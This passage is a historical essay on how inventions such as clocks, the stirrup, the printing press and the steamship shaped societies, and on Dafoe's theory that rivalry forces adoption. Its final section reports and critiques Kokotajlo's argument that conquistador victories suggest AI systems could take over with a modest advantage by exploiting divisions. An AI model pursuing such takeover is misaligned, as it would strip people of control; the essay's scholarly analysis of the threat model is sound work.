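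Eclipses could also have affected growth in ways that didn't involve clocks. Litina and Roca Fernández (2023), in *Solar Eclipses and the Origins of Critical Thinking and Complexity*, argue that eclipses made people more curious, which improved their skills and technology and eventually made their societies richer. They find that ethnic groups around the world that were exposed to more total eclipses tended to be more economically developed, and that people who saw one in childhood were more likely to enter a scientific occupation. Most of their ethnic data come from much later than the Middle Ages, so this does not prove that eclipses helped medieval towns. But their argument is close to Boerner and Severgnini's own explanation of why eclipses led to clocks. If curiosity also produced better mills or better schools, using eclipses as an instrument would overstate the effect of clocks on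 growth.

Boerner and Severgnini found that eclipse towns were no more likely than others to have a printing press, a university or a bishop. This is reassuring, although curiosity could have helped towns grow in ways these measures don't capture. They also ran placebo tests, replacing the medieval eclipses with 168 sets of eclipses from 2000 BC to AD 800 and from 1450 to 3000. If the medieval pattern mattered, the other sets should predict early clocks less well. Only 7 per cent of them had a stronger association with clocks than the medieval eclipses did, up from about 3.6 per cent in the working paper. These tests support the link between eclipses and clocks, but they don't test whether eclipses affected growth only through clocks.

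The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit from clocks after 1500, but it does not establish one. Even if it did, population figures alone could not show whether people worked differently, because the benefit might have come from better-run markets or from the skills of clockmakers, who were more numerous in the early clock towns by 1600.

### From tasks to hours

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American critic Lewis Mumford argued that the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. He thought clocks carried the regularity of monks' hours of prayer into the towns, where people began to treat time as a quantity they could measure, save and sell. The economic historian David Landes developed a similar view in *Revolution in Time* (1983). He distinguished obeying a public signal from the self-discipline of regularly checking one's own clock or watch,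 and he considered smaller, cheaper timepieces as important as the tower clock.

*Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) is the most influential account of how this change reached ordinary workers. It begins with what Thompson called task-orientation, in which people work until the job is done. Fishermen follow the tides, and farmers work long days at harvest and short ones in winter. Thompson quotes the playwright J. M. Synge, who stayed on the Aran Islands, off the west coast of Ireland. His hostess told the time by the shadow of a door-post on the kitchen floor. When the wind changed, she had to open the opposite door, and without the shadow to go by she often made his tea at three o'clock instead of six.

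An employer who pays for a day's labour loses money when the worker is idle, so hiring gives employers a reason to keep track of time. In 1641 the Yorkshire farmer Henry Best was already measuring his fields by how many days a good mower would need to cut them. Thompson argued that industrial employers went much further. Around 1700 the Crowley ironworks in north-east England deducted time spent in taverns, smoking or quarrelling from its workers' hours, and kept its clock locked so nobody could alter it. But many craftsmen still worked in bursts and took Monday off to recover from Sunday, a custom known as "Saint Monday".

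Employers tried to change these habits with fines, supervision, bells and schooling. In some early factories, masters put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and confiscated workers' watches. Thompson thought workers eventually accepted their employers' way of counting time and used it themselves. The first generation of factory workers learned the importance of time, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay.

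Thompson's account differs from Mumford's claim. Thompson declined to settle how far clocks caused the new sense of time and how far they were a symptom of it, and he noted that employers had timed work before clocks spread. In his account, the clock helped employers time work, which they already had reasons to do.

### Clock time without factories

Later historians have mainly disputed Thompson's dates and his emphasis on the factory. Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift, in *Shaping the Day* (2009), collected evidence from parish accounts, diaries and court records that people in England widely used clock time for many purposes centuries before industrialisation. Thompson himself thought that most English parishes must have had a church clock by 1600. Glennie and Thrift also objected that "time discipline" combines several things, such as using the same standard of time, keeping regular habits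 and coordinating with other people. A market trader, for example, could be punctual without working the same hours every day.

Medieval employers had also used public clocks to manage labour. On large building sites, they recorded hours and breaks and fined latecomers. But Boerner and Severgnini cite guilds in late fourteenth-century France that used the public clock to shorten working time, so that members would produce less and compete less with one another. Guilds in northern Germany did the same in the next century and pushed up their prices. The clock made both minimum and maximum working hours easier to enforce.

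The best figures on hours worked come from the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth. For *Time and Work in England 1750–1830* (2000), he collected about 2,800 witness statements from criminal trials in London and the north of England. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of the crime, so Voth could estimate when people started and stopped work and which days they took off. He concluded that between 1760 and 1830 the working day changed little, but the working year grew by several hundred hours, mainly because people stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off.

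Voth's results support Thompson's claim that Saint Monday declined, but they weaken his explanation, because much of the change took place in London, which had few factories. Households may have worked more to buy more goods or to feed more children. The figures are uncertain because witnesses to crimes were not a random sample of workers. Still, the method depends on witnesses who could give the hour, which suggests that people commonly knew the time.

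Slave plantations also timed labour without factories. In *Mastered by the Clock* (1997), the historian Mark Smith describes how planters in the American South used watches, clocks and bells to regulate field work in the decades before the Civil War. The people they enslaved received no wages and had no reason to share the planters' view that time was money, so the planters needed violence to enforce the schedule. Clock-timed work therefore did not require machinery or a labour market.

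### Japanese clocks with variable hours

Japan provides the clearest evidence that people can use mechanical clocks without adopting equal hours. Jesuit missionaries brought European clocks there in the sixteenth century. The Japanese divided the time from dawn to dusk into six units and the night into another six, so the length of a unit changed with the season. In Edo, now Tokyo, a daytime unit lasted about two hours and forty minutes at midsummer and less than two hours at midwinter.

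Japanese craftsmen adapted the clock to hours that differed between day and night and changed length with the seasons. The speed of an early European clock depended on a swinging bar with a small weight on each arm, and moving the weights outwards slowed the clock. At first an attendant had to adjust the weights at dawn and dusk. By the late seventeenth century, makers had added a second bar, and the clock switched automatically between a day speed and a night speed. The owner then needed to move the weights only about once a fortnight, as the days grew longer or shorter. Other makers kept the mechanism at a constant speed and put movable hour markers on the dial. In 1851 the inventor Tanaka Hisashige completed a clock that moved the markers automatically through the year.

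In *Peasant Time and Factory Time in Japan* (1986), the historian Thomas C. Smith showed that Japanese farmers planned their work closely even though they kept seasonal hours, and that farming manuals treated time as precious. The farmers thought of time as belonging to the family or village rather than as something an individual sold. When their descendants went into factories, they protested more about disrespectful employers than about timed work. The sharp break that Thompson described in England may therefore be partly due to English conditions.

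The new Meiji government abolished the seasonal hours by decree, along with the old calendar, from 1 January 1873. It wanted to bring Japan into line with Europe and the United States. The change also saved money, because officials paid monthly would have received thirteen payments in 1873 under the old calendar. People took time to change their habits. In 1920, nearly half a century after the decree, reformers set up an annual Time Day to encourage punctuality.

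Japan had mechanical clocks for about three centuries before it adopted equal hours, which it did for political and practical reasons. One practical reason was that the country's first railway, which opened in 1872, already used equal hours and minutes in its timetable.

### Railway time

Even in countries with equal hours, each town used to set its clocks by its own noon. Bristol, about 2.6 degrees west of London, was some ten minutes behind:

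2.6 degrees × 4 minutes per degree ≈ 10 minutes.

Differences in local time between towns hardly mattered to a traveller on a coach that took all day. Railways made them a nuisance, because passengers could miss their trains and timetables needed a separate correction for every station. Where trains ran in both directions on a single track, crews relied on the timetable to keep them apart, so watches that showed different times could cause a collision.

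The Great Western Railway adopted London time in 1840, and most other British railways did so by the end of the decade. Towns followed without any law requiring it. Some resisted at first. Bristol's Exchange clock got a second minute hand to show both local and London time, but the city adopted London time in 1852. By 1855 nearly all public clocks in Britain showed Greenwich time, although Parliament did not make it the legal standard until 1880. In the United States, the railways replaced about fifty local times with a few broad zones on a single day in November 1883. Congress did not make the zones law until 1918.

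A town could keep local time, but doing so became more inconvenient with each neighbour that changed. This pressure differed from the kind Mumford had in mind. A tower clock was useful even if no other town had one, whereas much of the value of a standard time comes from other people using it. Refusing standard time soon became impractical, whatever people thought of it, but countries had more choice over which standard to use. France kept Paris time until 1911.

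People who agreed on the time could still argue about how long to work. After years of complaints about employers tampering with factory clocks, Britain's Factory Act of 1844 required mills to regulate the hours of women and young workers by a public clock, or by another clock that an inspector had approved. Marx gave the nearest railway clock as an example of a public clock. In 1847 Parliament limited those workers to ten hours a day, and inspectors could use the public clock to check whether employers obeyed.

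## Why have the same inventions had different effects in different societies?

Japanese craftsmen adapted the European clock to Japanese hours, so the same invention supported two ways of keeping time. The stirrup, the printing press and the steamship also reached societies with very different laws, beliefs and economies, and scholars still disagree about why their effects differed. Some stress who controlled the invention, and others stress existing institutions or how many people had a use for it.

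### The stirrup and feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup led to feudalism in western Europe. By feudalism he meant a system in which lords granted land to followers who swore loyalty and served as mounted warriors.

White began by noting that a rider without stirrups who charges with a lance under his arm may fall off when the lance hits. Stirrups brace him, which puts the horse's weight behind the blow. This way of fighting is called mounted shock combat. White believed that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, understood this in the 730s and rebuilt his army around cavalry. Warhorses and armour were expensive, so Charles granted land to men who would fight on horseback. His successors, the Carolingians, then spread the system over much of Europe.

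But many other peoples had stirrups. Chinese riders used them by the fourth century and Byzantine cavalry by about 600, yet neither empire created a feudal system like the Frankish one in response. White knew this, and wrote that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". He credited Charles with seeing an opportunity that others had missed, so his explanation depends on one ruler's judgement as well as on the stirrup. John Sloan points out that White still had to show why the stirrup had this effect only among the Carolingians.

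In a 1963 article with Rodney Hilton, Peter Sawyer criticized White's theory about the stirrup as "technical determinism". He argued that the stirrup made new tactics possible but could not explain why anyone adopted them.

Later research also undermined the factual claims, as Hemming recounts in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published extensive evidence against a sudden change to cavalry under Charles. Matthew Bennett concluded from pictures that western riders did not use stirrups until at least a century after the supposed change, although archaeologists have found a few in earlier graves. In the 1980s Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that held the rider in place, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tried one on her own horse. Their work showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

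People who had stirrups also did not always fight the way White described. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. The Bayeux Tapestry, made some years later, shows Norman horsemen with stirrups still throwing their lances or stabbing overhand.

White's link between the stirrup and shock combat therefore fails, and the dates do not fit his link between the stirrup and Charles's army. The link between cavalry and land grants is more plausible, because rulers who collected little tax had few other ways to pay for expensive soldiers. But the shortage of money would then explain the grants with or without stirrups. Many historians also doubt that feudalism was ever a single system, so it is unclear what the stirrup is supposed to have caused.

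### The first printers

White later offered a more convincing chain of causes for the printing press. In *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White, 1974), he suggested that the spinning wheel made linen cheaper, which led to more linen rags, the best raw material for paper. By 1280, paper in Bologna cost about a sixth as much as parchment. As paper replaced parchment, the copyist's wages became the largest cost of a book, so copying by machine offered greater savings. White had no proof that paper kept getting cheaper, but his argument explains why someone might invest in a press in 1450 and not in 1150.

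Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. A printer had to pay for the paper and labour for a whole edition before selling any of it, and the equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Gutenberg borrowed the money from Johann Fust and lost his workshop to him in 1455.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, an interview with the historian Ada Palmer, reports in its introduction that Gutenberg sold perhaps seven Bibles in a small inland town, and that his creditor and apprentices also went bankrupt. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence. According to History of the Germans' *How Printing Changed the World*, Fust hired Gutenberg's apprentice Peter Schöffer and published the celebrated Mainz Psalter. The future Pope Pius II also wrote in a letter of 1455 that every copy of the Bible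 had found a buyer. But the more general point about markets is sound. A printer in Venice could send a few copies to each of many ports, whereas a printer in Mainz had fewer ways to reach distant readers.

### Did printing make cities grow?

Between 1450 and 1500, the price of books fell by about two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared 135 European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with 360 that did not, allowing for differences in size, location, universities and political institutions. The two groups had grown at similar rates in the fifteenth century, but in the sixteenth the cities with early presses grew about 21 per cent more.

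Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and no known book explained how to cast it until 1540. Most early printers had learned the secret in Mainz or from someone who had, so cities nearby tended to get presses sooner. A city about 2.7 times as far away as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and in the next century it grew about 3 per cent less. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a press:

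0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5 on a logarithmic scale.

Dittmar's more precise figure is 0.58, or about 79 per cent more growth. The table below converts this and his other main estimates to percentages.

| Cities compared, 1500–1600 | Extra growth of cities with an early press |
|---|---|
| 495 cities | 21% |
| 410 cities, using distance from Mainz | 79% |
| 45 seaports | about 300% |
| 157 cities that were not seaports | 11%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

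The figure for seaports is too large to take literally, since only 16 seaports had an early press. But the contrast with other cities suggests that a press was most valuable where people could use what it printed. Printers sold hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. Books were also heavy and easily damaged by damp, so readers in a printing city had better access to them.

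The effect of the printing press also varied between countries. In the sixteenth century, Spanish cities with a press grew much faster than those without one. German cities with a press grew only slightly faster, and Dutch ones grew more slowly. Dittmar notes that the Netherlands suffered religious wars, which printing had helped to provoke. The political effects of the press may therefore have partly offset its economic benefit.

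There is a more basic objection to the estimate based on distance from Mainz. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) uses computer simulations to show that distance from an arbitrary point often appears to predict where an idea or technology spread, even if it spread from somewhere else. This happens because neighbouring cities resemble one another in many ways. Dittmar found no significant effect on growth when he used distances from five other cities, but those estimates are too imprecise to offer much reassurance. Zhao's historical evidence is less damaging to Dittmar's estimate because it mainly concerns Martin Luther's ideas, which spread from Wittenberg and reached Basel within about two months, and a printed sheet could travel faster than the skill of casting type. The simple comparison's figure of 21 per cent seems a safer guide than the larger estimate.

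### Printing and the Reformation

The press's best-known political effect was helping Luther's protest against the Catholic Church become a mass movement. Between 1518 and 1530, printers in the German lands produced about ten million pamphlets, which were cheap and quick to make. Palmer regards pamphlets as a later and more disruptive stage of printing than books, and likewise treats computing, from mainframes to social media, as a single revolution.

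*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) found that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. It also used distance from Mainz, so Zhao's objection applies to it as well. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini) reached a similar conclusion. It also found that towns with a mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, probably because both machines needed people who could build and repair complicated metal parts.

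Printing presses alone were not enough to make a country Protestant. By Dittmar's count, Italy had 56 printing cities in 1500 and Germany had 40, yet Italy remained Catholic. German princes and city councils could protect reformers and take over Church property. In Italy, the papacy and most rulers worked to suppress reformers, and the Church used the Inquisition and lists of forbidden books. The press made it cheaper to spread a heresy, but whether people could practise it openly depended largely on who governed them.

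Historians also disagree about how much printing changed intellectual life. Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* argued that printing transformed European thought, partly because many readers could now consult identical copies. Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass reports that most specialists think Johns finally discredited her thesis. The variation among early printed texts does not change the evidence that books became cheaper.

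The popular version of Eisenstein's view goes further than the city data can support. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) says that printing "democratized" human inquiry and that every major European city had its own press within half a century, but 40 of the 100 largest cities had none in 1500. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), the book historian Sonja Drimmer objects to the slogan itself. She points out that printing depended on paper, transport and people who could already read, and that selling more copies of something is different from giving people political power. Much of what printers sold was also false. Drimmer is right about what printing depended on, but a large fall in price still gave readers access to books they could not otherwise have afforded.

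### Why Ottoman printing came late

People in Constantinople, the Ottoman capital, had known how to print for more than two centuries before Ottoman Muslims ran a press for books in Arabic script, which was also used for Turkish. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books there by the early sixteenth century, and Armenians and Greeks later opened presses. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, obtained the sultan's permission for the Arabic-script press in 1727 and published his first book, a dictionary, two years later.

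In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found no reliable evidence that sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, though many histories blame the delay in Ottoman printing on these bans. She traced the story to European writers. A decree of 1588 even protected European merchants who were selling printed books in Arabic.

White suspected that Muslim leaders saw cheap books as a threat to their position, although he admitted that this was a guess. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin made the idea more precise in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), arguing that the sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people that their rule was legitimate. Printing threatened the scholars' control over learning, so a sultan who encouraged it risked losing their support. Cannon did not threaten that control and helped sultans win wars, which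 would explain why the Ottomans adopted them quickly. The theory explains this contrast well, but there is little direct evidence that sultans refused requests to print.

Another explanation is that copyists wanted to protect their living. Müteferrika's permission to print excluded religious books, which were an important part of the copyists' trade, but the restriction would have suited religious scholars just as well. European copyists had a similar interest in stopping the press, but they had less power to do so because, as Dittmar notes, printing was a new occupation outside the existing guild rules.

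Demand may also have been too low. Few Ottomans could read. Printing in Arabic script also required many more pieces of type, because letters change shape according to their position in a word. Müteferrika produced only 17 works, mostly in editions of 500 to 1,000, and left unsold copies when he died in the 1740s. His press then stood almost idle until the 1780s. A ban cannot explain this slow growth, because printing was now legal. But his sales are a poor measure of demand in an open market, because he could not print the religious works that readers were most likely to buy.

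Low demand and political control probably reinforced each other. Religious scholars influenced what a printer could publish, and because they ran most of the schools, they also influenced how many people learned to read. It is hard to estimate how much harm the delay did because it affected the whole empire, leaving no Ottoman equivalent of Dittmar's comparison between otherwise similar cities.

### The steamship and limits on rulers

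The steamship offers more systematic evidence because it affected nearly every country with a coast, some far more than others. Luigi Pascali measured these differences using wind patterns, since a sailing ship cannot head straight into the wind. A fast sailing ship took about as long to go from Lisbon to Cape Verde and back as to Salvador in Brazil and back, although Salvador is much farther away. A steamship made the Cape Verde trip in half the time of the Salvador trip.

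The working paper *The Wind of Change* (Pascali, 2014) calculated the fastest routes between countries by sail and by steam, using a model like the one in the chronometer study. The average voyage took 998 hours by sail and 468 by steam, or 391 with the Suez Canal open. The paper then compared these times with more than 23,000 records of trade between pairs of countries.

In the 1850s, a voyage that took 1 per cent longer by sail was associated with about 0.8 per cent less trade, while voyage times by steam made no clear difference. By the 1870s, longer voyages by steam were associated with less trade, and sailing times made no clear difference. Steam engines had been driving ships since the start of the century, but early ones burned so much coal that ships had little room for cargo on long voyages. Coal use per unit of power fell by more than half between 1855 and 1870, and more ports began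 to stock coal.

To estimate how much of the growth in trade was due to steam, Pascali looked at countries whose voyages shortened by different amounts. His calculation assumes that steam cut voyage times by half and that each 1 per cent cut raised trade per head by 1.28 per cent. The typical country's trade rose by 1.20 on a logarithmic scale between 1860 and 1900, so the share due to steam was:

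0.5 × 1.28 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 53 per cent.

Given the margin of error on the middle figure, the share could be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly all. Earlier researchers used freight charges instead of voyage times, and some found that cheaper shipping contributed very little. Pascali objects that freight charges also depended on demand and on shipping cartels, which could keep prices high even as costs fell.

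*The wind of change* (Pascali, 2017) found that more trade made only a small number of countries richer, those with "more inclusive institutions". One possible reason is that factories are more efficient near suppliers, customers and each other. Cheap shipping lets factories in a few countries supply the rest of the world, while other countries lose their manufacturers and specialise in crops or minerals.

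Pascali rated each country from 1 to 7 by how far laws, courts and representative bodies limited its ruler in 1860. Countries that scored 5 or more gained from trade, and the others lost. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published figures, *Is globalization good?* (2017), trade reduced growth in income per head by a third in countries with weak institutions and raised it by a tenth in those with strong ones.

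The evidence about institutions is much weaker than the evidence about trade routes. Countries that limited their rulers' power also differed from others in many ways, so Pascali used death rates among early European settlers as an instrument for institutions. He reasoned that Europeans created better institutions where they could survive. But death rates also reflect climate and disease, which may have influenced whether a country could build factories or had to depend on tropical crops. In the working paper, the instruments also predict trade and institutions too weakly to give reliable estimates. They score about 6 on a test where economists usually want at least 10.

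Another possible explanation is that the gains came from manufacturing. The American Economic Association notes that countries that specialised in it tended to have better institutions than farming countries. Colonial rule also complicates the comparison. About half the countries with a score were colonies in 1860, and their governments could not freely set tariffs to protect local manufacturers, whatever limits the law placed on the local ruler. Pascali tried to separate colonies from independent states, but the results are too imprecise to settle the matter.

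### What three cases can support

People had much more control over some of these inventions than others. In most of Europe, anyone with enough money and skill could open a press in the fifteenth century, whereas Müteferrika needed the sultan's approval. Governments had less control over steamships, because foreign companies could bring them to a country's ports without anyone there building or buying one. A society that could postpone printing for centuries might therefore have had little chance of avoiding the effects of steamships.

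Demand mattered once people had access. Merchants in ports had an immediate use for printed manuals, while Müteferrika struggled to sell what he was allowed to print. Existing institutions influenced both access and demand, so the three factors are hard to separate. Historians can also use institutions to explain almost any result after the fact, crediting them when a country gains from an invention and blaming them when it loses. To avoid this, researchers would have to define good institutions before looking at the results, as Pascali did with his seven-point scale.

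These inventions are famous partly because scholars have argued about their different effects, so we can't tell from them how common such differences are. A fairer sample would include inventions that had similar effects in different societies, such as smallpox vaccination, which reduced deaths from the disease under monarchies, republics and colonial governments. It would also include inventions that changed very little anywhere.

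Still, the press and the steamship show that a machine's capability does not by itself determine its social effects. They also suggest that its direct effects are easier to predict than its social ones. Steam shortened voyages on almost every route, and presses made copying cheaper wherever printers could sell enough books to cover their costs. But who became richer and which church people attended varied much more between societies.

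## When does competition leave a society little choice about a technology?

Ottoman rulers went without an Arabic-script press for more than two centuries but took up cannon quickly. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general explanation for such differences, which he called military–economic adaptationism. A society can refuse a technology as long as refusing doesn't leave it vulnerable to its rivals. If they gain enough power from the technology, the society must eventually adopt it too or lose wealth and territory to them.

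### How rivalry narrows the choice

Dafoe started from a disagreement among scholars. Those who study one invention closely, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, usually find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries usually find trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as faster transport and rising energy use. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe compared them to scientists studying water, who would be right to credit the wind if they watched ripples and the moon if they watched tides.

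Dafoe argues that communities choose technologies for many reasons, including taste, religion and politics, but every community needs resources and must eventually compete with its neighbours. If one neighbour adopts an arrangement that makes it richer or stronger, the others can copy it or risk falling behind. Over generations, the weaker arrangements disappear, and technology seems to have dictated the course of events even though people made every decision. Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

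This can happen without much conquest, because leaders see what happened to other countries and change before it happens to them. That makes the mechanism hard to observe, since a government may buy the same guns whether it fears invasion or admires foreign fashions.

Competition leaves a society little choice about a technology only when three conditions hold. Rivalry must be strong enough to make falling behind dangerous, the options must differ substantially in the power they provide, and the rivals must be unable to make or enforce an agreement to leave the technology alone. For three centuries, Japan kept hours whose length varied with the season, perhaps partly because no foreign power became more dangerous by using hours of equal length.

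The argument can easily become circular. If historians call an arrangement powerful because it survived, then powerful arrangements survive by definition. A fair test needs a measure of power that doesn't depend on survival, such as the range of a gun or the output of a factory.

One of Dafoe's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of rivalry. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept small local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until the Second World War made them too costly. In fact, Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the weakness of the local systems. This still links the grid to war, but Britain might have built it anyway, because large power stations made cheaper electricity.

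Milner and Solstad ran a broader test in *Technological Change and the International System*. They tracked how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies over two centuries, including railways, telephones and tractors. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Milner and Solstad reason that established interests usually resist new technology, and that governments are more willing to override this resistance when they fear foreign rivals.

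The study's data include more than 90,000 observations, but the world has only one distribution of power at a time. That distribution had few large shifts in two centuries, and other things changed in the same periods, including trade and the technologies themselves. The study is therefore moderate evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption. It does not test whether countries that adopted slowly lost out.

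### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The popular version of the story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Perrin claimed that the Japanese fought with guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century, but returned to the sword and stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Dafoe repeated much of this in the interview, saying that Japan "lost the technology".

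Historians of Japan agree about the first part of the story. Lorge (2012) writes in *Japan and the wars of unification* that firearms became indispensable to Japanese armies soon after the Portuguese introduced them in 1543. But Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected the rest since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. In 1687 peasants in the domain of Matsumoto owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. In 1745 the 955 households in the villages of Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they had 586.

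The Tokugawa shoguns, who became Japan's military rulers in 1603, did restrict guns. They had won a long civil war and wanted to keep weapons from lords who might restart it. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), the shogunate authorised a single centre of gun-making in 1607, and later paid its gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns. Its control was far from complete. Gunsmiths in another city, Sakai, produced 3,883 guns in 1653, sixteen years after Perrin's date for the end of gun use. Farmers needed guns to scare boar and deer away from crops, and the shogunate licensed this. By about 1700 Sakai's output had fallen to 500 or fewer, but an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation nationwide.

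Warriors kept their guns too. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, which they treated as a martial art like archery. But the guns hardly improved. From 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, but it never replaced the older matchlock.

This corrected history fits Dafoe's mechanism better than the popular version. People kept guns for the jobs that remained, and gunsmiths had little reason to improve them when there were no battles to win. But it is much weaker evidence that a society can choose to renounce a powerful weapon. The shogunate limited guns to protect itself at home, and it could enforce the limits because it had already defeated the other lords. It could also risk falling behind foreign armies because Japan is an island. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that a state on the Asian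 steppe would have had much less freedom to limit guns.

That freedom ended after July 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships, two of them steam-powered, to demand that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty. After years of political conflict and civil war, the shogunate's opponents set up a new government under the Meiji emperor in 1868. That government abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

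Japan's two centuries of slow military change followed by fifteen years of upheaval roughly match what Dafoe's theory implies, but the upheaval had domestic causes as well as pressure from foreign fleets. The shogunate was already short of money, and the powerful domains of Satsuma and Chōshū had long resented its rule. Some Japanese scholars had also called for foreign weapons or stronger coastal defences decades before Perry came. Rivalry left Japan little choice about modern artillery but more about its constitution, which it based partly on Prussia's.

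### Why China responded more slowly

China faced the same foreign powers as Japan and came under attack earlier. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and Britain and France defeated it in the Second, of 1856–60. Yet its reforms between 1861 and 1895 were limited, even though it seemed better prepared than Japan to respond. China had a central bureaucracy that recruited officials by examination, while Japan was still divided among hereditary lords. The Chinese court did not announce reforms like Japan's until 1901, and the dynasty collapsed in 1912.

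*Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) explains the contrast by the size of the states and the number of fronts they faced. A small state under threat has too few resources, so it gains by pooling them under one government. A very large state has more resources but struggles to direct them centrally. If it leaves defence to its provinces, each may rely on the others to pay for it, but a central government responds slowly to distant threats and local needs.

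Until the Opium Wars, every major invasion of China had come from the north. Afterwards, China had to defend its southern and eastern coasts against European navies while Russia pressed on its land frontier. In 1858 it gave up about 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid fighting on two fronts. In 1874 two senior statesmen, Zuo Zongtang and Li Hongzhang, openly disagreed about whether to put the land frontier or the coast first. To defeat the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the court also let provincial leaders raise their own armies and keep more revenue, and it never fully recovered those powers.

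This explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it. China also suffered a civil war that killed at least 20 million people, and its Manchu rulers had reason to fear arming their Chinese subjects. Russia fits the theory poorly. It was even larger than China and had several frontiers to defend, but it reformed its army after losing the Crimean War in 1856 and stayed intact for another sixty years.

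Dafoe argues that states that fail to adapt lose ground, so China's losses fit his argument as well as Japan's success does. This makes the argument of limited use for forecasting unless it specifies who will adapt, as Koyama and colleagues try to do. The argument would be weaker if many weak states stayed behind for generations beside strong rivals and lost nothing. Staying behind without such losses has become easier since 1945, because conquest of whole countries has become rare. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, but he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates reform.

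### Small forces and large empires

Japan had fifteen years to reorganise after Perry's arrival, while the Aztecs and Incas had much less. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used their defeat to argue that a small party can overpower a far larger society without an enormous technological lead. He concluded that AI systems might be able to do the same with only a modest advantage over the rest of the world.

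Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean trade. He took Malacca with about 1,200 men. Kokotajlo attributed these victories to advantages in technology and strategy, arguing that three such cases within thirty years are hard to explain by luck.

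The researcher Matthew Barnett replied that the American empires fell mainly because of diseases to which their people had no immunity. This would also explain why the Portuguese, who had no such advantage in Asia, captured ports there but no large inland states. The timing in Mexico partly supports Barnett. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and took its ruler hostage in 1519, before smallpox reached the city, but its people drove him out in June 1520, killing many of his men. He captured the city only after smallpox had killed many of its defenders, including the next emperor.

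Local allies were at least as important. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall stresses that most of the soldiers on the Spanish side were indigenous. Tens of thousands of them, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Pizarro arrived just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war, and supporters of the losing side joined the Spanish. Even Albuquerque had local help, including from a Hindu privateer at Goa.

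Kokotajlo can answer that the Europeans ended up in charge of these alliances, so recruiting allies was part of how a small force won. That seems right, but then the precedent depends on divisions among the people under attack. The Tlaxcalans had an enemy nearby and little reason to expect the Europeans to become a greater danger.

Albuquerque's conquests are the best case for Kokotajlo's argument because disease does not explain them and the opposing forces also had cannon. But they fell short of a takeover. Portugal never conquered the large states inland, failed to take Aden in 1513, and could not keep other merchants out of the spice trade for long.

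Societies also resisted better when they had time to copy the invaders. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and new tactics during the sixteenth century and stayed independent of Spain for most of the colonial period. A modest lead in weapons was most decisive when the other side was divided, ill or surprised.

### Inventing first and spreading widely

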